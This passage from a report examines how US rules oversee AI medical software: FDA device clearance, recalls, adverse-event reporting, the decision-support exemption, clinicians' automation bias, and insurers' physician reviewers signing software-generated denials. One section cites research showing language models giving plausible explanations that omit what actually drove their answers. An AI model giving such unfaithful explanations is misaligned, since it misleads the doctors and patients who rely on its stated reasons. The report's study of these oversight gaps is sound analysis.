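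The FDA's public files suggest that many makers do little testing beyond the minimum. Hayes (2025), in *Study*, reports that a team led from the University of Bern examined 903 AI-enabled devices and found clinical performance studies for 55.9% of them, most often using past patients' data. For almost a quarter, the maker said it had done no such study, and for nearly a fifth the files didn't show whether it had. Lunde (2026), in *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, linked only 34 of 1,357 devices to registered prospective trials, which follow patients forward in time. Three of the 1,357 had evaluations of outcomes such as death or readmission to hospital. That is very low, even though the counts miss any trial that nobody registered or published, and few people would demand a mortality trial for a program that removes noise from images.

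### What the comparison takes for granted

A 510(k) review happens at one point in time, so its evidence applies to the version the maker tested. This works well if the model is fixed, or "locked", because it produces the same figure every time from the same scan, while a tired sonographer might not. But a fixed model is still subject to drift, for example if the hospital buys scanners that produce sharper images than any in the training data.

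The comparison of technologies is less reliable, because it depends on the reviewer seeing which differences matter. An engineer who reads that a new hip implant has a thinner stem knows that it might crack, and can ask for a fatigue test. A reviewer who reads that the heart software contains a neural network trained on 40,000 scans learns much less, because two networks could both fit that description and fail on different patients. Like the bank's validator, she has to rely mostly on tests, and she needs some idea of which patients to test.

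FDA scientists tried to "break" the models in devices under review, tested them in a variety of clinical situations and checked whether their performance deteriorated over time, according to Tuoi Tre News' *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries* (2026), a Reuters investigation. But their unit lost about 15 of its 40 AI scientists to layoffs and departures in early 2025, and two former employees said that some reviewers' workloads had since nearly doubled. The health department says that the FDA applies the same rigorous standards to these devices as to any other and is still recruiting.

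### How a chain of predicates changes the device

A device with 510(k) clearance can serve as the predicate for a later device. The table below shows an invented chain for the heart software, in which each maker cites the device in the row above.

| Cleared | How the device produces the figure | What the user can check |
|---|---|---|
| 2006 | The user traces the chamber's outline and the software calculates its volume | The outline, which is her own |
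| 2013 | The software finds the outline with rules that programmers wrote | The outline, which she can correct |
| 2019 | A neural network draws the outline | The outline, though not why the network put it there |
| 2024 | A neural network estimates the figure straight from the video | Whether the figure seems plausible |

The intended use never changes, each step looks modest, and nobody compares the 2024 device with the 2006 one. Yet between the first row and the last, the user has lost the outline that let her catch a mistake.

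Accuracy could decline in the same way. If the 2006 device is off by 5 percentage points on average, and each maker's test allows one more point of error than the previous device had, the 2024 device could be off by 8. Newer software is often more accurate, but comparing each device only with the previous one wouldn't reveal a gradual decline.

Real predicate chains mix learned and conventional software. Almarie and colleagues identified 141 different predicates behind the 510(k) clearances of 2024. Of these, 91 were on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices and 50 were not. The median predicate had been on the market for 2.2 years, and the oldest dated from 2006. Alexander Everhart, an expert on device regulation at Washington University, told Reuters that makers satisfy the rules by citing earlier devices with no AI capabilities. Roughly a third of the predicates in these figures fit that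 description. However, the researchers looked only one step back, so a predicate with machine learning may have a conventional predicate of its own. The FDA also says its list is incomplete, so a few of the 50 may contain learned systems.

The FDA can ask for performance data whatever the predicate was, so a new device may have been tested even if its predicate is old. But the chain weakens the predicate's safety record as evidence. Ten years without complaints about software that added up a sonographer's own tracings is almost no evidence about the safety of a network that needs no tracings. In 2023 the FDA drafted advice on how makers should choose predicates and when they might need clinical data, but it still hadn't finalised these documents in August 2025, according to MedTech Dive.

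### Approving the changes in advance

Makers of learned systems want to retrain them as new data arrive. Some models could in principle update themselves in use, but a maker can also keep each version fixed and replace it every few months. Either way, the device in the hospital is no longer the one the FDA reviewed. Makers normally need a new submission for a significant change, as McDermott+'s *FDA Issues Final Guidance on PCCPs for AI-Enabled Devices* explains. The median review takes about five months, so a company that retrained its model every quarter would usually have a newer version before the FDA cleared the previous one.

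The FDA's answer is the predetermined change control plan, which the maker submits along with the device. The agency published final guidance on these plans in December 2024 and issued the current version, *Marketing Submission Recommendations for a Predetermined Change Control Plan* (2025), the following August. In the plan, the maker describes the modifications it intends to make, explains how it will develop, validate and introduce them, and assesses their likely impact. If the FDA authorises the plan along with the device, the maker can carry out those modifications without a further submission for each.

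For the heart software, the company might state in the description that it will retrain the model to work with three more brands of scanner. Under the method, it might have to test the new version on 600 new scans from at least five hospitals, none of them used in training. The new version would need an average error of no more than 6 points overall and no more than 7 for any age group or either sex. In the impact assessment, the company would discuss the risk that improving results on the new scanners will worsen them on the old ones, and explain how it would find out. The company can release the new version to hospitals only if it passes, and can do so that same week.

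A plan about scanner brands doesn't cover the company offering the software for children or having it recommend a drug. Brown and Szewczyk (2025), in *FDA Issues Guidance on AI for Medical Devices*, note that the FDA also explains when a change still requires a new submission and which labelling and quality duties apply.

This is a sensible way to deal with retraining, and more definite than anything in the US bank guidance. The FDA can't examine every future version, so it examines the test that each version must pass. Clearance then assumes that the maker chose the right test, which is a narrower assumption than the old one that the device stays as approved.

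That narrower assumption can fail too. Of the 600 test scans, perhaps 18 come from patients with an irregular heartbeat, a group nobody thought to list. If retraining doubles the share of seriously wrong figures in this group from 10% to 20%, the test will contain about four such errors instead of two, and no one will notice. Small losses can also add up. If the plan compares each version with the one before and tolerates half a point of extra error, ten updates could add 5 points. The company can prevent this buildup by comparing every version with the one the FDA cleared.

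A plan also doesn't help much when the maker changes nothing. It governs modifications to the software, so a hospital's switch to cheap handheld scanners doesn't trigger any of the plan's tests. Somebody has to notice that the software is performing worse. The maker can promise in its plan to check for this, but only in the places it thinks of.

Take-up was low at first. Almarie and colleagues found plans in the public summaries for 28 of the 168 devices authorised in 2024. The final guidance came out only that December, so later figures may be quite different.

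### What recalls can tell us

If clearance lets through devices that don't work properly, some should later be recalled, meaning the maker corrects them or takes them off the market. In *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (*JAMA Health Forum*, August 2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues matched 950 AI-enabled devices with the FDA's recall records in November 2024. They found 182 recall events involving 60 of the devices, or 6.3%. The makers attributed 109 of the events to diagnostic or measurement errors and 44 to delays or loss of function.

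About 43% of the recall events came within a year of clearance, which the researchers describe as roughly double the rate for all 510(k) devices. These 79 early events came from perhaps 30 devices, since 96.6% of the devices had no recall in their first year. The comparison with other devices is weak because the FDA had cleared many of these products quite recently. A device that has been on sale for 18 months can't yet have had a recall in its fourth year, so a sample with many young devices will contain a high share of early recalls even if the devices are no worse than others.

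The odds of a recall were 2.8 times as high (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7) for devices with no reported clinical validation (testing on patients or their past data), after adjustment for company type, clearance period and medical specialty. If companies recalled 3% of validated devices, this ratio would imply that they recalled about 8% of the rest.

Tinglong Dai, the study's corresponding author, told MedTech Dive that the lack of required clinical studies is "one of the most important drivers of the recalls". The study can't establish this, though it may be true. A company that skips validation may also write worse software or manuals, in which case a trial alone would not have prevented the recall. The researchers relied on the FDA's public summaries, so some makers may have done studies that never appeared there. A recall also requires somebody to find the fault, so a bad device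 that few clinics use and nobody monitors may never be recalled. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices but accounted for 92% of the recall events, which Lee and colleagues suggest may reflect pressure from investors for faster launches. The difference could equally arise because large companies sell to more hospitals and have more staff looking for problems.

Some of the recalls were probably unrelated to learning, since 27 of the events involved physical or biochemical hazards. But the researchers couldn't count faults that makers quietly fixed in ordinary software updates.

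A later study is less conclusive. In June 2026, Ren, Fraser, Caiani and colleagues, in *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence-Enabled Medical Devices*, returned to the 903 devices of the Bern study, 43 of which (4.8%) had a recall by the end of August 2024. The median time to recall was 458 days. Devices with missing information about clinical studies were recalled at 1.39 times the rate of devices with published studies (the hazard ratio). But the 95% interval runs from 0.84 to 3.52, so their rate might be somewhat lower or more than three times as high. The researchers conclude that missing information "was associated with a higher chance of recall", which is a bit stronger than this interval supports.

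Their other estimates are even less precise. Problems with how people used a device were associated with a hazard 3.33 times as high, but the interval runs from 0.97 to 10.71. Such a wide interval is hard to avoid with only 43 recalled devices. The two studies also drew on nearly the same FDA list, so the second doesn't independently confirm the first. Together they make it plausible that untested devices lead to more recalls, but the size of the effect is very uncertain.

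Lee and colleagues acknowledge that recalls were uncommon in both studies, but they still suggest that the FDA might require prospective testing or let clearances lapse if no confirming data are provided. The low number of recalls is reassuring only to the extent that failing devices are detected.

### Why a missed finding rarely produces a report

The FDA learns about problems with devices on sale mainly from reports in its Manufacturer and User Facility Device Experience (MAUDE) database. Manufacturers, importers and facilities such as hospitals must report certain events, including deaths, serious injuries and malfunctions that would be likely to cause either if they happened again. Patients and clinicians can report voluntarily. *Tracking the Presence of Software as a Medical Device* notes that the database can't show how common a type of event is, because people may underreport it.

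The unreported errors of learned systems are likely to include some of the worst. Suppose that in one year the heart software gives normal figures to 200 patients with weak hearts. Most go home without treatment or further tests. Sixty come back within six months, and a new scan shows the problem. For 50 of them, the cardiologist reasonably assumes that the heart has got worse since the first scan. In the other ten cases, a doctor opens the old images and sees that the first figure was wrong. Six of these doctors blame the sonographer's poor images or their own haste. Four blame the software, and one of them reports the error to the FDA, which therefore receives one report for 200 errors.

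The opposite mistake is much easier to catch. If the software gives a healthy 30-year-old a figure of 35%, the cardiologist will probably look at the images again that afternoon. Reports will therefore overrepresent false alarms and underrepresent missed findings. Banks similarly don't find out which of the applicants they refuse would have repaid.

A missed finding does sometimes get reported. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) describes a patient who received a negative result from a HeartFlow heart analysis in January 2019. The patient later had serious chest pain, and a scan showed that the result was wrong. HeartFlow reported the event as an injury, although it concluded from its own investigation that a human analyst, not the software, had made the mistake. The error was discovered because the patient became ill and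 had another test.

Babic and colleagues linked 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 to AI-enabled devices. Nearly two thirds concerned just two products, a system that identifies microbes and a blood glucose monitor. Their makers may be diligent about reporting, and MAUDE doesn't record how many people use a device, so these counts don't show that the two are dangerous. Two of the 943 reports were classed as deaths, but the reporters didn't indicate that the device was responsible in either case. All the reports lacked the location of the event, and 73% lacked information on whether a health professional had reported it, compared with 43% for devices in general.

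Better forms would help with the missing details, but some failures don't show up in any single case. Babic and colleagues imagine a device that gives a patient an 80% chance of having a disease that she turns out not to have. That result alone doesn't show a malfunction, because one in five patients given that figure should not have the disease. But if the device gives the same 80% to 100 patients and only 30 have the disease, its estimates are clearly too high. A doctor who sees only three of those patients can't tell. A doctor who finds a device useless may also stop looking at its output, and most people wouldn't think to report that.

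Medical device reporting was designed for devices that break. When a pump stops, a nurse sees it and knows the pump is at fault. A program that is wrong about one patient in 20 still looks as if it is working, so the hospital can meet every reporting duty without anyone discovering the errors.

### The surgical navigation reports

In February 2026, Reuters described injuries that people do notice. Acclarent, then part of Johnson & Johnson, announced in 2021 that it had added machine learning to its TruDi Navigation System, which shows surgeons where their instruments are during sinus operations. The FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury in the roughly three years before the announcement, and has since received unconfirmed reports of at least 100 malfunctions and adverse events. According to the reports, at least ten people were injured between late 2021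 and November 2025, mostly in operations where the system allegedly showed surgeons the wrong position for their instruments.

Two patients who had strokes after their operations have sued in Texas, alleging that the system's AI contributed to their injuries. One also alleges that Acclarent aimed for only 80% accuracy in some of the new technology. Acclarent denies the allegations and says it distributed the system but didn't design or manufacture it. Integra LifeSciences, which bought Acclarent in 2024, says there is "no credible evidence" of a causal link between the system or its AI and any injury. Reuters could not verify the claims, and both cases were still under way in February.

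The yearly rate of reports rose roughly ninefold, from eight in about three years to at least 100 in about four. That would be alarming if surgeons had used the system equally often in both periods, but MAUDE doesn't contain the number of operations, and a ninefold increase in use would leave the rate per operation almost unchanged. News of AI in the product may also have made surgeons more willing to blame it. The lawsuits can't settle the general question either, because the same surgeon allegedly performed both operations and the cases may share other factors besides the software.

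Reuters found at least 1,401 reports from 2021 to October 2025 about products on the FDA's list of AI-enabled devices. At least 115 of those reports mentioned problems with software, algorithms or programming. At least 16 reports claimed that Medtronic's heart monitors had failed to recognise abnormal rhythms or pauses, but none of these mentioned an injury. Medtronic said it had reviewed all 16 episodes and that its device had missed only one abnormal event. Another report alleged that Sonio Detect, a program for prenatal ultrasound, labelled fetal structures as the wrong body parts. That report didn't mention any harm to a patient, and Samsung Medison, which owns the program, said the report didn't indicate a safety issue.

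Anyone who knows anatomy can spot a wrong label on a fetal scan, and a torn artery is obvious to everyone in the room. These reports justify investigating the products concerned, but they are little help in estimating how often a learned system misses something that nobody else sees.

### The FDA looks for another way to find out

In September 2025 the FDA asked the public how to measure the performance of AI-enabled devices in real use and what should trigger a reassessment, according to Crowell & Moring's *FDA Seeks Input on Real-World Performance of AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. In August 2026 it published a discussion paper on devices that use generative AI (FDA, 2026). In a passage quoted in RAPS's *FDA seeks feedback on framework for regulating GenAI devices* (2026), the agency's device centre accepts that tests developed for "bounded inputs and fixed outputs" may not suit these devices,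 because the range of possible inputs and outputs may be too large to sample.

The FDA is therefore considering whether to accept more uncertainty before a device goes on sale and rely more on monitoring afterwards (Crowell & Moring 2026, *FDA Seeks Input for Regulating GenAI-Powered Medical Devices*). That might be reasonable if the monitoring were good. With the present reports, the FDA would be relying less on an imperfect test and more on a system that barely records missed findings. The FDA's paper is neither draft nor final guidance (Lenz 2026, *Regulating a Moving Target*), and it drew more than 500 comments. In October the FDA listed two related documents among its priorities for the next 12 months: final guidance on managing AI-enabled devices over their whole life, which has been in draft since January 2025, and a first draft of guidance on generative AI (Taylor 2026, *FDA to prioritize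 guidance on AI, surgical robots next year*).

The most concrete step is a contract with ECRI, a patient safety nonprofit. ECRI (2026) announced on 3 December that it would monitor the real-world performance of AI-enabled devices for the FDA. Two weeks earlier, its chief executive, Marcus Schabacker, said ECRI was looking for hospitals to help develop a way to measure how devices perform over time where clinicians use them, according to Health Data Management's *ECRI says it will work with the FDA* (2026). ECRI's existing network for reporting device problems now also accepts reports of AI errors, though this still depends on someone noticing the error.

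Yesil (2026), in *FDA Contracts Post-Market AI Monitoring Infrastructure*, adds that ECRI will analyse 12 months of data, publish dashboards and recruit hospitals until March 2027. He calls the project a nationwide surveillance system, which seems premature while it is still recruiting hospitals and more than 1,600 authorised devices are on the market. It could still reveal problems that don't show up in individual reports, such as a program whose figures drift upwards after a change of scanner. To find the weak hearts that the software missed, however, ECRI would need the patients' later diagnoses or a cardiologist to remeasure a sample of the scans labelled normal.

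## Can a clinician's review replace regulation of decision support software?

The duty to report injuries to the FDA applies only to products that meet the legal definition of a medical device. Much clinical decision support, meaning software that gives health professionals recommendations about a patient's care, doesn't meet that definition. Its makers need no 510(k) clearance and don't have to tell the FDA that the product exists. Congress excluded this software from the definition on the assumption that a trained person would judge each recommendation before acting on it.

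Suppose a family doctor sees a 70-year-old woman with a bladder infection. Software reads her record and recommends nitrofurantoin, a common antibiotic, with three lines of explanation. If the doctor knows the drug and looks at the record herself, a mistake by the software will probably do no harm. If she accepts the recommendation after a glance, nobody has checked it, because no regulator examined the software either.

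### Four conditions for leaving the device rules

The software industry pressed Congress to clarify the law while the FDA was working on a broad programme to regulate stand-alone medical software, according to *The Challenge of Regulating Clinical Decision Support Software After 21st Century Cures* (2018). Congress responded in December 2016 with the 21st Century Cures Act, which took five categories of software out of the definition of a device. One of them is decision support that meets four conditions:

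1. It isn't intended to process or analyse a medical image, a signal from a diagnostic test, or a pattern such as a heart tracing.
2. It displays, analyses or prints medical information, such as a patient's diagnoses or a clinical guideline.
3. It supports or makes recommendations to a health professional about preventing, diagnosing or treating a condition.
4. It is meant to let the professional "independently review the basis for such recommendations", so that she doesn't rely primarily on them.

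Examining a product can show whether it reads scans, but not whether doctors really review its recommendations. Under the Act, only the software's intended use matters. The FDA's current guidance on these conditions, *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), recommends that makers list the data their product needs, describe in plain language how they developed and validated it, and have it flag missing data for the patient at hand. Makers may take another approach if it also enables independent review. They may need to test usability "in some cases", but a company that concludes its product qualifies can simply start selling it.

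The condition on independent review moves the safety check from the regulator to the doctor. An FDA reviewer looks at how often the software is wrong across several hundred patients, while the doctor considers only whether nitrofurantoin suits the patient she is treating. She may catch the wrong drug today, but if the software makes the same mistake for one in five patients with weak kidneys, she can't tell that from a single case. She might learn this from the maker's description of its validation studies, if the studies looked at such patients and she had time to read about them.

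The Act lets the health department bring software back under the device rules if it finds, after notice and comment, that serious harm is reasonably likely, according to a footnote in the FDA's *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2022). But the department would need evidence of harm to make that finding, and nobody is required to report it.

### What the FDA changed in January 2026

The FDA replaced its 2022 guidance on 6 January 2026 and issued a slightly corrected version on 29 January. The statute hadn't changed, but the agency now reads it more generously.

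| | 2022 guidance | 2026 guidance |
|---|---|---|
| A single specific recommendation | Makes the software a device | Still makes it a device, but the FDA won't enforce the device rules if only one option is clinically appropriate and the software otherwise qualifies |
| A risk score for a disease | Counts as a specific output, so the software is a device | No such general statement; a long-term heart risk score is an example of what the FDA will tolerate |
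| Urgent decisions | Fail the conditions on supporting the professional and on independent review | Fail the condition on independent review |
| Automation bias | More likely with a single output, and when time is short | More likely when time is short |
| Summary of the method | The logic or methods | The general approach, in detail that suits the user |

The antibiotic software closely resembles one of the FDA's new examples, a program that recommends a specific antibiotic based on symptoms, recent hospital stays and earlier antibiotics. If the program also analysed spectroscopy data to diagnose the infection, it would remain a device the FDA intends to oversee. A program may recommend a single course of care for chronic back pain, but not for back pain after an accident, when the patient may need immediate help.

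Software that analyses scans, heart tracings or continuous glucose readings still counts as a device. So does anything that gives its recommendations to patients instead of professionals, and any program that raises an alarm about a stroke or sepsis. The FDA's reasoning about alarms is sensible, because a doctor with two minutes to act can't review much.

Software can also fail the condition on independent review when the decisions it supports aren't urgent. The FDA describes a program that suggests follow-up after a mammogram. Its maker trained it on 100,000 cases from ten clinics. The program is a device because the maker doesn't adequately disclose which information it uses, how independent the test data were, or which variables influenced a recommendation.

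The new tolerance for single recommendations is harder to apply. National Law Review notes that the FDA doesn't explain how it will judge whether only one option is appropriate. The tolerance is also circular, because it fits best when the recommendation is already correct. If the software wrongly recommends nitrofurantoin, another option was appropriate. A learned system makes thousands of recommendations, and its maker can't know in advance which patients will have only one good option.

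### Arguments for and against the change

Marty Makary, then FDA commissioner, said the revision would "cut unnecessary regulation and promote innovation" (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026, *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood*). The best legal argument for the revision is that none of the four conditions mentions the number of options. Under the 2022 reading, a company could stay outside the device rules by adding two inferior drugs to the screen, which would lengthen the doctor's task without obviously making it safer.

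Requiring FDA review can also delay useful software, and a small company might never start a months-long 510(k) review for a program that mostly looks up guidelines. Doctors already consult textbooks and colleagues without the FDA's permission. *Chamber Comments on FDA's Generative AI Medical Device Framework* (2026), the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's October response to the FDA's August discussion paper on generative AI devices, warned that a framework poorly calibrated "in either direction" could delay patients' access to useful tools. It also asked the agency to exclude software that doesn't meet the statutory definition of a device.

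Critics can object that the FDA made these changes without asking for public comment, which Gonzalez and Newberger call unusual for revisions of this size. Some of the clinicians who would do the reviewing also seem reluctant. Vaidya (2026), in *Developers, not doctors, should be held accountable for generative AI medical devices*, reports that provider groups want the FDA to make technology companies responsible for these products' safety, arguing that the makers are best equipped to evaluate them. The groups were commenting on products that the FDA regulates, but their argument applies even more strongly to exempt software, which may have no outside evaluator except the doctor.

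According to RAPS's *Experts favor a new regulatory framework for clinical AI models*, former FDA commissioner Scott Gottlieb wants Congress to write specific rules for models that academic medical centres build for themselves, instead of treating them as commercial devices or leaving them unregulated.

### The Epic sepsis model

Hospitals have relied on clinicians to check a model that the FDA hadn't cleared. Epic, an electronic health records company, built the model to estimate an inpatient's risk of sepsis, a life-threatening response to infection. Hundreds of US hospitals had adopted it by June 2021, when Andrew Wong, Karandeep Singh and colleagues at the University of Michigan published an external validation of it in *JAMA Internal Medicine*.

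The study covered 38,455 hospital stays, 2,552 of which involved sepsis. At the study's alert threshold, Epic's model flagged 6,971 stays, and 843 of these involved sepsis, so a doctor would have had to assess about eight flagged patients to find one case. The model missed the other 1,709 cases, or 67%. It flagged only 183 patients with sepsis whose doctors had not given them antibiotics in time. When a patient with sepsis was compared with one without, the model gave the patient with sepsis the higher risk score 63% of the time; guessing would achieve 50%. Epic had reported 76% to 83%.

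Epic replied that the researchers hadn't tuned the model, which it said hospitals should do before using it. In 2022 it revised the model and advised hospitals to train it on their own patients. A small randomised trial at MetroHealth in Cleveland, published that year, was more encouraging. When emergency staff and a pharmacist saw the model's alerts, patients received antibiotics after 2.3 hours instead of 3.0.

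In 2024 another Michigan team found that much of the model's apparent skill reflected what doctors already suspected. Before patients met the criteria for sepsis, the model ranked their risk correctly 62% of the time. When the researchers also excluded predictions made after doctors had begun to act on their suspicions, it did roughly as well as chance. A doctor who orders a blood culture and then sees a high score may take it as a second opinion, although the score may partly reflect her own order.

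The main problem with Epic's original sepsis model was missed patients rather than opacity, since the model was a fairly simple statistical formula. A doctor can dismiss a false alarm, though this takes time, but she has no alert to review when the model misses a patient. The FDA's guidance now treats sepsis alerts as devices, so Epic's model would not qualify for the exemption under the agency's interpretation. However, a program that estimates long-term heart risk can also miss patients, and the FDA will leave some of those programs unregulated.

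### What clinicians do with wrong advice

Researchers can test whether review works by giving clinicians advice that is sometimes wrong. The most useful trials also record what clinicians would have done without the advice. In *Real-Time Artificial Intelligence Diagnostic Copilot in Simulated Primary Care Consultations*, Cusacovich, Pinilla and Garcia Castro (2026) had 13 Spanish family doctors hold 260 spoken consultations with simulated patients whose conditions were hard to diagnose. In randomly chosen consultations, an assistant built on OpenAI's GPT-4o listened and displayed possible diagnoses with brief reasons.

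Doctors could submit up to three diagnoses. They missed the right one in 37.7% of consultations without the assistant and 25.4% with it. When the assistant's main suggestion was wrong, the doctor's first answer matched it 55.8% of the time. The assistant also ran unseen in the other consultations, where doctors' first answers matched its wrong suggestions 38.8% of the time. Only the 17-point difference could be due to the advice, and with so few doctors even that might be chance. The trial didn't test whether the reasons helped. At least one researcher is affiliated with Medsys AI, which makes the assistant, and the comparison favors the assistant because the unassisted doctors couldn't look anything up.

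Spitzer, Hendriks and colleagues (2026) tested explanations in *The effect of medical explanations from large language models on diagnostic accuracy*. They asked 101 US radiologists to diagnose 20 published cases from scans and short descriptions. One group had no AI, and the other three saw GPT-4's advice in different formats, with its errors uncorrected.

| What the radiologists saw | GPT-4's first diagnosis was right | Change in radiologists' accuracy compared with no AI | Radiologists followed GPT-4 when it was wrong |
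|---|---|---|---|
| One diagnosis, with little or no explanation | 75% | +5.0 points (could be chance) | 25–31% |
| Five ranked diagnoses, with short justifications | 65% | +2.5 points (could be chance) | 63–80% |
| One diagnosis with step-by-step reasoning | 80% | +12.2 points | 30% |

Spitzer and colleagues conclude that step-by-step reasoning helps doctors detect the model's errors. In their data, radiologists who saw this reasoning rejected wrong advice more often than those who saw the ranked list, but about as often as those who saw a diagnosis with hardly any explanation. Part of the benefit may have come from GPT-4 being right more often when it wrote out its reasoning, although some of it remained after the researchers adjusted for that.

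Radiologists in this study followed a wrong first answer on a list more than twice as often as a wrong single answer. This conflicts with the FDA's 2022 guidance, which cited a 2004 conference paper for the view that a single answer encourages automation bias more than a list does. The comparison is imperfect because GPT-4 made mistakes on different numbers of cases in each format, but it gives the FDA some support for dropping that claim.

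Training doesn't seem to remove the problem. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* reports a 2025 trial of 44 doctors in Pakistan who had completed a 20-hour course on AI, including how to evaluate its output critically. Each had 75 minutes for six written cases and could consult recommendations from ChatGPT-4o. About 70% did so, according to NEJM Clinician's *When AI Steers Clinicians Wrong*. For half the doctors, the researchers had planted errors in three of the six recommendations. These doctors scored 73.3% for diagnostic reasoning, against 84.9% for those given error-free advice. After adjustment, the gap was 14 points. If the errors affected only the cases that contained them, the loss on those cases was about 28 points. Both groups had access to AI, so the trial can't show whether flawed advice was worse than none. It also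 didn't compare kinds of explanation.

An earlier experiment on mammograms, which didn't involve a language model, found much larger effects. *Augmentation or erosion?* describes how Dratsch and colleagues showed 27 radiologists suggestions that supposedly came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82.3% of mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 45.5% when it was wrong. For inexperienced radiologists, the figures were 79.7% and 19.8%. The perfect start was artificial, but radiologists might come to trust a good product just as much because of its actual performance.

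Some clinicians defer much less. *Clinicians' Trust in AI-Based Clinical Recommendations Across Controlled Primary Care–Style Clinical Vignettes* cites a study by Küper and colleagues in which 223 dermatologists relied mostly on their own judgment. In the citing paper's own study, the participants, mostly nurses, accepted half of the incorrect recommendations. *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions* describes a trial with real patients, in which researchers couldn't distinguish notes by doctors who had a chatbot's help from other doctors' notes. The doctors apparently weren't copying the chatbot's assessments. This is more reassuring than any simulation, though the trial tested only one chatbot.

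Doctors who review software's recommendations can reject correct ones as well as wrong ones. Medical Economics cites a 2025 review of 52 clinical studies in which teams of physicians and AI did no better than AI alone.

Expertise seems to help clinicians catch software's mistakes. *Factors influencing the effectiveness of artificial intelligence-assisted decision-making in medicine*, a review of earlier studies, found that experts were less likely to follow incorrect advice. But *Performance of Large Language Models in Diagnosing Rare Hematologic Diseases* found that a model's diagnoses improved the performance of less experienced doctors but not of specialists. The doctors whom the software helps most may therefore be the least able to catch its mistakes.

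Wrong advice can do harm even when the average effect is good. Suppose correct advice raises doctors' accuracy by 20 points and wrong advice lowers it by 30. The software then helps on balance if it is right more than 60% of the time, because at 60% the gains and losses cancel out (0.6 × 20 = 0.4 × 30). This is a strong argument for letting doctors use accurate software, and today's models are considerably better than GPT-4. But it depends on the software's accuracy, which the exemption doesn't require anyone outside the company to measure.

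Better software also makes review harder to sustain. Suppose the family doctor gets 100 recommendations a week and needs three minutes to check each one. If one in 100 is wrong, she spends an average of five hours finding each error. If the next version is wrong once in 1,000 times, she spends 50 hours per error and would be unlikely to keep checking. Insurers' physician reviewers face a similar temptation to stop.

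### When the software writes its own reasons

Conventional decision support software might recommend nitrofurantoin because a guideline lists it for bladder infections and the patient's record shows no allergy. A doctor who checks those two reasons has checked the actual basis of the recommendation. A language model generates both the recommendation and the explanation, and the explanation might not describe what led to the recommendation.

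In a 2023 experiment, Miles Turpin and colleagues gave language models example questions in which the right answer was always option A. The models then tended to choose A on new questions, even when it was wrong, and wrote plausible explanations that didn't mention the pattern. Spitzer and colleagues also acknowledge research showing that a model's explanation may not reflect how it reached its decision.

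Suppose the 70-year-old woman has weak kidneys, which make nitrofurantoin less effective and more dangerous. Her kidney test result is in a scanned letter that the model missed. The model's explanation for recommending the drug is that it is a standard choice, she isn't allergic to it and she hasn't taken it recently. The doctor can confirm all three statements in a minute and still prescribe the wrong drug, because the explanation contains only what supports the recommendation. The FDA's advice to flag missing data would help only if the software detected that the result was missing.

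The answer depends largely on what "basis" means in the statute. If it means the medical evidence for a recommendation, a good argument with sources is enough, however the model reached its answer. There is some case for this standard, since doctors may also construct their reasons after deciding. If "basis" means whatever actually produced the recommendation, an explanation written by the model may not disclose it. The difference matters most for future patients. A doctor who reads fifty sound explanations may come to trust the software, but if they don't describe how it works, she learns little from them about when it will fail.

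The FDA's guidance partly supports both readings. The agency still thinks a doctor should be able to understand how the software applied its logic to the patient. But the background information it asked for in 2022 included "algorithm logic or methods", while in the corresponding sentence of the 2026 guidance it asks for information about "underlying sources". It also still oversees some software whose information nobody can trace to accepted sources. A language model that retrieves guidelines and cites them therefore probably has a better chance of exemption than one that answers from its general training. The citations let a doctor check the medical claims, but they don't show that the model relied on the cited sources.

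The FDA's mammogram example implies that a doctor should know which variables influenced a recommendation. A language model will readily produce such a list, but the agency doesn't explain how a maker could show that the list is accurate. Doctors also don't reliably object to bad explanations. In the trial by Spitzer and colleagues, radiologists who saw step-by-step reasoning followed a correct diagnosis 90.8% of the time when the explanation was correct and 94.0% when it was wrong.

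## When a rule requires a human decision, does the human still decide?

Health insurers also employ doctors to check what software proposes. Unlike the family doctor who reads a recommendation for nitrofurantoin, these doctors never meet the patient, and they decide only whether the insurer will pay. Many rules let an insurer refuse payment on medical grounds only if a physician or another qualified person makes that decision. If that person signs without examining the case, the review is nominal. The patient can't tell whether this happened, because the letter carries a doctor's name either way.

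### Who may refuse to pay for care

US health plans usually cover care that is "medically necessary", meaning roughly that accepted medical standards support it for a patient in this condition. Insurers can generally let software approve a claim, but the rules for refusing one are stricter. For more than twenty years, California has allowed only a licensed physician, or another licensed professional competent to judge the clinical issues, to refuse care as unnecessary. Medicare Advantage plans, the private plans that cover more than half of the people on Medicare, must have a physician or another professional with suitable expertise review a medical refusal before they issue it. Federal rules for employers' plans are looser and require the plan to consult a health professional only when the patient appeals, although these plans often promise in their own documents that a doctor will decide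 from the start.

These rules specify who must decide, but mostly not what that person must read. That omission was reasonable when the medical director received a refusal as a file with a nurse's notes in it.

### Cigna and the 1.2-second review

In the fall of 2021, Nick van Terheyden, a Maryland physician with persistent bone pain, had a $350 blood test that confirmed a vitamin D deficiency. Cigna, which managed his employer's health plan, refused to pay, and one of its medical directors signed a letter saying the test had not been medically necessary. ProPublica, working with The Capitol Forum, reported in March 2023 that the same medical director had denied roughly 60,000 claims in one month.

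The claim had gone through a system called PxDx, short for procedure-to-diagnosis. Cigna staff had listed the tests and treatments they considered acceptable for particular illnesses. Software compared each claim with the list and sent those that didn't match to medical directors as proposed denials. Former Cigna doctors told ProPublica that they signed these in batches without opening a patient's file. According to internal records seen by the reporters, Cigna's doctors denied more than 300,000 claims this way in two months of 2022, spending an average of 1.2 seconds on each.

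At the reported pace of 1.2 seconds each, all 300,000 refusals made over the two months would have taken 100 hours. At five minutes each, they would have taken 25,000 hours, or two months of full-time work for about 78 doctors. One medical director refused 121,000 claims in those two months, and would have needed about five years of full-time work to give each of them five minutes.

The time doctors spent on each claim varied around the 1.2-second average. One former Cigna doctor described submitting 50 refusals in about ten seconds, or 0.2 seconds each, so other claims must have taken longer, and doctors may have reviewed a few properly. But with an average that low, they can't plausibly have read many files.

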